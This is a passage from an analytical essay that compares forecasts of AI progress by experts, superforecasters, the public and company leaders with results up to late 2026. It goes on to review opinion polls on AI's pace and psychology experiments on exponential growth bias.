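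Experts get up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and the panel also ties rewards to accuracy through a "proper scoring rule", which makes honesty the best strategy. The best-known such rule, the Brier score, is

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who privately believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 70%. Hedging at 50% gives an expected score of 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

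Respondents differed somewhat from the full group of invitees. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14% of invitees. Another difference was that 8% of respondents worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and the results barely changed, though reweighting can't correct for unrecorded traits.

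In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days. The median member of the public expected 50%. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch article, 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected scores of about 90% by 2030. By September 2026, the best score was 94%.

Experts also underestimated progress in programming. In November and December 2025, their median forecast for AI's score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump looks larger than it was. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 at that point and that the previous leaders,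 which had solved one each, had solved three between them.

### Eight-hour tasks

The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the median answers.

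| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Year a model reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That passed the public's median forecast for the whole year and came close to the other two medians.

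The near-term forecasts were reasonable on the old trend. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which was METR's original estimate. The longer-term forecasts are much harder to explain. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 takes another 1.2 doublings, but over four years. The medians therefore imply that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to more than three years for experts, about 20 months for superforecasters, and nearly eight years for the public.

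A group's median date doesn't describe a path that any member believes in, and some people may have doubted that METR could still measure horizons that long. But if the 80% horizon kept doubling every seven months from the May figure, it would pass eight hours around February 2027. It may already have passed eight hours. If the week-long tasks in METR's November update mean a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still a sixth to a quarter of that, the 80% horizon is now roughly seven to ten hours.

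Panelists in the same wave revised their wider views slowly. In both 2025 and 2026 they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity counts as level 8 and agriculture as level 9. The average rating among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

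### The question about three futures

An early result from the panel drew a lot of attention but was misreported. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then forecast what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each description as the closest to reality. The paper as first released presented these shares as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

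Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning, because that chance also depends on how certain the forecaster is of the figure. The institute accepted the point, and the corrected *Introducing LEAP* gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The error doesn't affect the panel's numerical questions, such as the one on FrontierMath.

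Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours by 2030, and respondents had no way to say they expected less. One of the researchers replied that choosing the slow scenario as "best matching" covered slower outcomes too. The scenario also included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, and it predicted that AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems. AI progress in mathematics exceeded that last prediction within a year. A scenario that combines so many predictions can be too fast on some and too slow on others, which is a good argument for asking about one quantity at a time.

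### Mathematics in 2026

The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This was 28 years earlier than the researchers' median forecast. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the work took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

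Other groups' forecasts were closer but still far off. Panel experts in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. They gave only a 20% chance that it would help substantially with a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is December 2035, from just 17 people. This question is stricter because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Todd, who is more bullish than most, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict such a result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

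Judgements of what AI could already do went out of date nearly as fast. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* said that the Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans, and that AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's list of open problems. By the autumn, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counted ten of the list's 49 problems as solved. AI alone had solved five, and people working with AI had solved the other five, including one in each of the two hardest categories.

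In May, a mathematician bet in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that AI mathematics was not about to reach a plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could explain away as easier than expected. This proved right within four months, but "soon" and "many" are so vague that the forecast would be hard to score alongside one with a date.

### People who expected rapid progress

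Forecasters who expected dramatic change did better than most on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, who mostly came through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate. For two benchmarks, the table also gives the higher starting score after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which some forecasters had seen.

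| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Some who gave much higher percentages expected job losses and safety worries to bring AI to everybody's attention within the year. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much others think about it.

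One year of forecasts doesn't settle the longer-term debate. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still think the gains will matter little for jobs.

The AI Futures Project also wrote "AI 2027", the best-known of the very fast forecasts. In this scenario, published in April 2025, AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its numbers for 2025 with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

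Progress on SWE-bench Verified was especially slow. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June. However, its revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and most of the scenario's descriptions of events were correct. For time horizons, the result depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model projected, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

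A multiplier of 65% is a smaller miss than it sounds, because stretching the scenario's calendar by that factor moves its takeoff only from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario also didn't present 2027 as a median forecast. That year was closer to the single most likely one, with much of the probability later.

### Company leaders, and a check on Todd's figures

The broadest comparison is by Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the expert panel. In October 2026 he scored superforecasters, experts, the public, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the slowest, and experts as somewhat better. In his view, only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and they were off only slightly. A reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

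Most of his numbers agree with their sources, with some qualifications.

| Measure | Todd | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% (Epoch AI) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2025 | 53% | 33% on one quarter's hard problems (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Expected 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours for "most" | 3 hours for the public, 3.4 to 3.5 for the others (Forecasting Research Institute) |
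| Pace relative to "AI 2027" | 70–90% | 65%, later about 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo) |

The programming scores may come from different sets of problems, but both are far above the experts' 14%. The range for "AI 2027" comes from a later update, not the original grading. None of this changes his ranking of the groups.

His verdict on company leaders is the least secure part. *Introducing LEAP* collects some of their forecasts. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. That date passed without anything most people would recognise as such an AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI by 2026 or 2027 that was "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". His forecast still has a year to run.

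*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous AI Forecast Ledger, grades more strictly than Todd and finds a worse record. By September it had marked four of five settled predictions as missed, including Musk's, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year. Five cases is a tiny sample, and whether agents had "joined the workforce" is subjective. The main difference is that the ledger counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. Todd's approach is more useful for planning a budget, though the ledger's may be better for deciding whether to take a chief executive literally.

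Bold one-year predictions often fail, even when the forecasters have no product to sell. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the forecasts in the annual report's 2018 to 2024 editions. Of the report's ten forecasts from 2025, two came true and five partly did.

### A revision in five days

METR reported on the speed-up at Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and five days later the AI Futures Project sharply revised its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario.

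They focus on when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expected this soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In May, the panel's median expert had expected a roughly similar kind of AI around 2050.

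The change was this large because the new evidence fit the team's old model so poorly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November, so either the observation was wrong or the model needed to change. The team then tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between about mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the versions of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

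The team updated its forecast quickly, published its reasons, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. But the revision relies heavily on METR's report, which leaves both the size and the cause of the speed-up uncertain. If Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI, a smaller revision would have been right. Nobody can score the forecast until the end of 2027.

Forecasters who use all the available evidence should be surprised in both directions, so their earlier revisions shouldn't predict later ones. The AI Futures Project has revised in both directions. By February 2026 Lifland's median for full automation of coding had moved later, to the early 2030s, and in November the dates came forward again. AI researchers have mostly moved their dates earlier. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, the median date for human-level AI was 13 years earlier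 than in a similar survey the year before. A run of revisions in the same direction suggests that each was too small. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises another possibility, that experts tend to place such AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked.

### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd blames his early misses mostly on expecting trends to revert. At the start of 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. The panel's answers on time horizons fit this explanation and show even more reversion. For 2026 its members used the old seven-month pace, although METR had published a faster one in January, and for later years they assumed a pace slower than any METR had measured. Expecting a boom to fade has failed for AI several years running, although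 it is usually sensible and would have helped with hydrogen in the 2022 tournament.

Another cause is that some forecasters started from old numbers. The 2025 survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined yearly revenue, based partly on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw, while actual revenue grew to 4.8 times the true starting figure. Actual revenue was therefore 1.9 times the forecast. The outdated starting point and faster growth than expected contributed almost equally to this error, by factors of 1.36 and 1.4.

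The same problem affects one of Todd's examples. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues record that respondents saw a baseline of 2%, which the underlying study later raised to 4.1%. The panelists had therefore forecast a doubling. If the later figures are comparable, the real increase was about 40%, so the panel overestimated growth even though its forecast was too low.

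Some of the errors in benchmark forecasts may come from misreading the scale. Todd admits he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as one from 10% to 20%. On the scale behind a capability index, going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 units and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Near the top, equal advances add fewer and fewer points. People who think in plain percentage points should therefore expect too little progress when models score low and too much when they score high. In the 2025 survey, the only overestimate in the table was on SWE-bench Verified, which started highest. That fits this explanation, but the forecasts for FrontierMath, which started lowest, were almost exactly right, and some of the people who overestimated SWE-bench Verified had explicitly reasoned from the S-shaped path that scores tend to follow.

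How slow forecasters look also depends on which questions they are asked. An older analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power, measures of research publishing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Developers train their models to do well on benchmarks, and benchmarks make convenient forecasting questions, so a set of questions mostly about benchmarks will make forecasters look slow. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right, so questions about jobs and growth would have made them look well calibrated.

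Any scoring done in 2026 will also be skewed toward finding forecasts that were too slow rather than too fast. The public's 2037 date for eight-hour tasks can already be proved too late, but a prediction that something will happen by the end of 2027 can't fail before then.

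## Surveys of what people believe about AI and its pace

Surveys reach far more ordinary people than forecasting panels do, but most ask for opinions. A respondent could say both that AI is moving too fast and that she can't trust the references it gives. The first answer is a judgement about what is good for society, which no benchmark could disprove, while the second is a belief about what AI can do, which can go out of date. Pollsters ask about AI's pace much more often than about its present abilities.

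### Opinions about the pace

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 points.

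Other pollsters asked similar questions earlier in the year. The figures below come from a Fox News poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and from two polls by the survey company YouGov, reported in *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) and *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). The last column leaves out people who chose none of the three answers.

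| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 25% | 8% | 66% |

A clear majority answered "too fast" in every poll, but the polls differ too much in wording to show a trend. Between YouGov's two polls, taken three weeks apart, the share giving that answer fell by six points. The three answers in the first poll add up to 100%, while 12% of people in the second chose none of them. If those people are excluded, the share saying "too fast" rose slightly between the two polls.

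The party gap also varies, from 5 points in YouGov's later poll to 22 in AP-NORC's. Views of AI may have become more partisan before the November elections, or the AP-NORC wording, which was about development in the United States, may have made respondents think of national politics.

Polls that repeated a question word for word show that opinion of AI has worsened over the past year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar recent rise, from 31% to 39%, but the figure was 40% in 2023, so the longer trend is flat.

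In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, so some of those who say AI is moving too fast may mean too fast for institutional norms to keep up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would like to slow AI's development but not stop it.

### Beliefs about what AI can do now

Gallup and Bentley University asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share answering "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, and hardly moved for hiring recommendations. The share who thought AI was better at helping with homework rose from 26% to 29%. These changes are small for a period that began around the release of GPT-4.

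It's hard to say how many of the people answering "worse" are mistaken, though. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of more than 500 studies of AI in medicine, only 5% of which used real clinical data. A respondent who doubts AI's medical advice may not know how well AI now does on exams, but may still not be wrong about how well it works with patients.

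YouGov has asked about reasoning more directly, with confusing results. In its poll of late May, 43% of Americans said AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than humans', 21% about the same and 17% better. Seven weeks later, in YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 33% said AI could think better than the average person and 29% said worse. A new model is unlikely to explain such a big swing. The first question compared AI with "humans", which might bring a brilliant scientist to mind, while the second compared it with the average person.

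In the July poll, 44% rated AI above people on questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% rated it below. For complex reasoning the split was 33% to 28%, and for creativity it was 25% to 37%.

The AI Index, published in April, gives test results from about the same time. Several leading models had matched or beaten human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, so the 28% were out of date if "complex reasoning" means problems like those. But the best model read an analogue clock correctly only half the time, which gives some support to respondents who were thinking of everyday reasoning.

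The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports on a 2025 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow. Only 4.4% of developers, who would seem better placed to judge, said AI tools handled complex tasks very well, and about 40% said poorly or very poorly. Over that year, the best results on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100%. The developers were judging work in their own projects, where the evaluation gap applies. They may also stop thinking of a job as complex once a tool does it reliably, so the tool would keep seeming to fail at complex tasks even as it improves.

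None of these surveys can measure expectation lag. To measure it, researchers would need to ask people a question such as "Can the free version of ChatGPT write a working program that takes a skilled programmer an hour?" while testers tried the same task. The researchers could then find the date at which the average belief was true. Such surveys are scarce, so nobody knows whether the public is six months or three years behind, or whether the lag is growing.

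### The gap between experts and the public

The AI Index highlights a 50-point gap between the 73% of AI experts and the 23% of American adults who expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. The gap is 48 points for the economy and 40 for medical care. Few in either group expect a positive effect on elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

These figures come from a Pew survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October of that year, before reasoning models were common. The data were about 20 months old when the AI Index came out.

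More than three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. This gap concerns whether AI will be good for people rather than how capable it is. The experts were authors and presenters at AI conferences, and people who expect a technology to do harm may be less likely to make a career of it. The experts may well be right that they will benefit. Their forecasts of the pace of progress can be checked against what happened, and they have mostly predicted faster advances than the public did but still underestimated the pace.

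For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and staff at Anthropic, where the researchers work. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time a suitable task takes by at least three-quarters, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work, while 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs.

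Anthropic's staff work in an unusually favourable setting for AI and have a stake in its success. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason alike about AI's consequences but start from different beliefs about what it can do.

### What technical workers think AI adds

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students and 87 software engineers. It asked both how much more value they produced because of AI and how much faster they worked, since the two can differ a lot.

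Suppose a researcher spends two hours of her 40-hour week using AI to build a data dashboard that would take 20 hours without it. Her week's work would have taken 58 hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.45. But she would never have built the dashboard without AI, and if it's worth no more to her project than two hours of her usual work, she has produced no extra value.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Three different questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. For one of these questions, METR also asked about other dates, and the median multiplier was 1.3 for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The extra value, meaning the amount above a multiplier of 1, therefore more than tripled in the first year, from 0.3 to 1, but was expected to grow by only half in the second, to 1.5. Respondents thus expected growth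 to slow, like the forecasters who assumed that time horizons would grow more slowly.

METR has several reasons to think the answers may be too high. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew of METR's earlier trial, in which developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Two of the value questions also produced different answers, although METR had designed them to produce equivalent ones.

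The sample is also far from typical. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR still considers the averages plausible and would like to survey the same people again, which would test the respondents' forecast for 2027.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a survey by the software company Atlassian, where the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools didn't get worse. Developers may have begun to forget how long the work used to take, or stopped counting the hours they now spend checking as "saved". A change in who answered the survey could also produce a drop that large. Whatever the reason, self-reported savings are a bad guide to whether the models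 have improved.

### How exposure changes beliefs

Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. In all four fields, participants said attitudes to AI tools became more positive with use, particularly when the employer supported it. One clinician said that colleagues had initially disliked AI tools but were trying them after the hospital launched a secure language model. In law, where news of misuse had made people very cautious, one participant called it "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work at all. These accounts fit the theory that people do what they think their colleagues approve of. But only two of the 16 came from law, and the researchers found many of their candidates through published articles about AI, so they probably heard little from people who had tried it once and stopped.

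Using AI more doesn't necessarily make people's beliefs about it more accurate. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot for the first time while thinking aloud. All had used other chatbots or voice assistants, and they applied their existing beliefs to Copilot. Some wrote long prompts because they believed more detailed prompts get more detailed answers, and others wrote short ones because they believed Copilot loses track of long ones. They had picked up these ideas by trial and error, from friends or on social media, and none mentioned guidance from a developer. When Copilot failed, they often blamed their own wording.

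Many also believed that Copilot would give the same answer to the same question in future as long as its sources hadn't changed. But the model itself may also change, and someone who doesn't expect that has no reason to retry a task that failed last year. Seymour and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first went on to underestimate it, as Ruth has done since the invented reference.

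Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use has risen since 2024, but that the public's views of AI and its pace are mostly negative, even among younger adults. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. People can find chatbots increasingly useful while growing more unhappy with their effect on the job market.

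### How wording and news move the answers

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them. Many people also chose a middle answer when one was available. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, and 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup let people answer "equal amounts", and 52% did, while 39% expected more harm and 9% expected more good.

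Measures of trust have a similar problem. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) changed its answer options, so the figures behind its reported rise in the share of developers with some trust in AI output, from 31% to 87% in a year, are not directly comparable. The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks or only when they can easily check the result. Just 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

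People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of respondents named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes an October 2025 survey of 500 American adults. Half agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been picturing. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed, compared with 31% of the 36% who had also considered society.

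News coverage could therefore shift the overall result without changing anyone's opinion of AI's usefulness. If the share of respondents thinking about society doubled to 72%, and each group answered as before, agreement would fall from about 51% to 40%. A pollster would report that Americans had turned against AI, although the main change was that more of them were thinking about social effects such as layoffs rather than their own use of a chatbot.

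### Whether "too fast" goes with knowing how fast

No survey described here both tests people's knowledge of AI progress and asks what they think of its pace. The closest is YouGov's late-May poll, in which 65% said AI was advancing too quickly but only 38% thought it reasoned at least as well as humans. Even if all of the 38% also found the pace too fast, that leaves 27% of the public, or just over two-fifths of those who found it too fast, who didn't say AI reasoned that well.

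Comparing age groups suggests, if anything, that people who rate AI's abilities higher worry less about its pace. Among adults under 45, 48% thought AI reasoned at least as well as humans and 28% thought the pace was about right. Among older adults, the figures were 31% and 18%. But younger people differ from older ones in many other ways, and people can rate AI highly without knowing how quickly it has improved.

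Quinnipiac, by contrast, found that half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited, at 12% against 3%, so feeling informed seems to go with both stronger concern and stronger excitement. People rated their own knowledge, and those ratings may be wrong.

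Quinnipiac also found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 38% said it was moving about as fast as they had expected. That 38% could include both people who predicted this year's results and people who haven't noticed them. Among the youngest adults, 64% said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers, yet 54% of each generation said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

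## Experiments on how people judge fast change and revise their beliefs

Surveys and interviews suggest that people who use AI more think better of it, but they can't show whether use changed their minds or whether people who already liked AI used it more. Experiments can separate these explanations by assigning people to groups at random. If people randomly chosen to read a warning answer differently from those who weren't, the warning is very probably the reason. But participants usually do something much simpler than keeping up with AI, such as guessing a later number in a series.

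### Guessing where a series is heading

In the first experiment of this kind, published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers that grew by a constant factor and asked them to estimate a later one by intuition. The estimates were far too low, an error now known as exponential growth bias.

Three years later, Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summed up the error in a formula. If a series really multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by

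α × e^(βb),

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. Someone who made no error would have 1 for both. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, b is 1, and the value four steps later is about 8,100. A person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would guess 330. This is the same as thinking the doubling time is five times as long as it really is.

People used the same multiplier at every step, whether they estimated one year at a time or went directly to the final year. They apparently understood that the series grew by multiplication but misjudged how fast it grew.

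In their own experiment, Wagenaar and Timmers divided 128 psychology students at Leiden into groups and gave them 20 seconds per problem. Some groups saw a growth path as three numbers, and others saw the same path as five or seven. Students who saw more numbers made worse guesses. For the series that ends at 148, the fitted results imply a typical answer of about 780 from students who saw three numbers and 320 from those who saw seven. The researchers attribute this to people looking at the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same path is shown with more numbers.

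Savings and debts grow exponentially too. If $10,000 earns 7% a year for 40 years, it becomes about $150,000, whereas adding a flat $700 a year gives $38,000. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow by a flat amount each year over 40 years. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with a stronger tendency to underestimate exponential growth borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other characteristics. But researchers can't assign this bias at random, so some unmeasured trait might explain both the bias and the borrowing.

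*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of known US cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

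That result is weaker evidence of the bias than it looks, because a person who understood growth but hadn't followed the news would make the same pattern of errors by giving five fairly similar numbers. The other two studies are more informative because they randomly assigned people to different instructions.

### Ways of presenting growth that reduce the error

In the second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week fitted the true curve better than the other group's, though still not well. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then guessed the number 15 days ahead. Half of them also wrote down an estimate for every third day until then, and their final estimates were 173% higher than the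 other half's.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that working step by step makes no difference. The results probably differ because people in the older experiments had to work out the growth factor themselves and carried a wrong one through every step. Lammers and colleagues supplied the doubling time and spaced the steps to match it, so participants only had to double repeatedly.

Both instructions also raised support for social distancing, but this effect is less certain, because chance alone would produce differences that large about once in 50 tries in the second study and once in 40 in the third. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which adapted the design for politics students in Germany, also reports that teaching aids reduced the bias and raised approval of the measures. The American researchers asked for opinions in the same session as the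 instructions, so their studies don't show whether the extra support lasted beyond it.

The units used to describe growth also affect how people judge it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) randomly divided 227 Swiss university students, none of them in science or mathematics, into two groups. Both groups imagined a country with 974 infections and guessed the number 30 days later. One group read a daily growth rate, and the other read the equivalent doubling time.

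| Growth described as | True number | Median guess | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 1,000,000 | 256,000 | 67% |

For the faster disease, the typical guess was too low by a factor of 67 when students saw a growth rate and by a factor of about 4 when they saw a doubling time. The students who saw the growth rate did only a little better than if they had assumed straight-line growth, which would add 26% of the original 974 cases every day and give about 8,600. Students showed the bias even though they knew about it. In the two groups, 83% and 91% said that most other participants had guessed too low.

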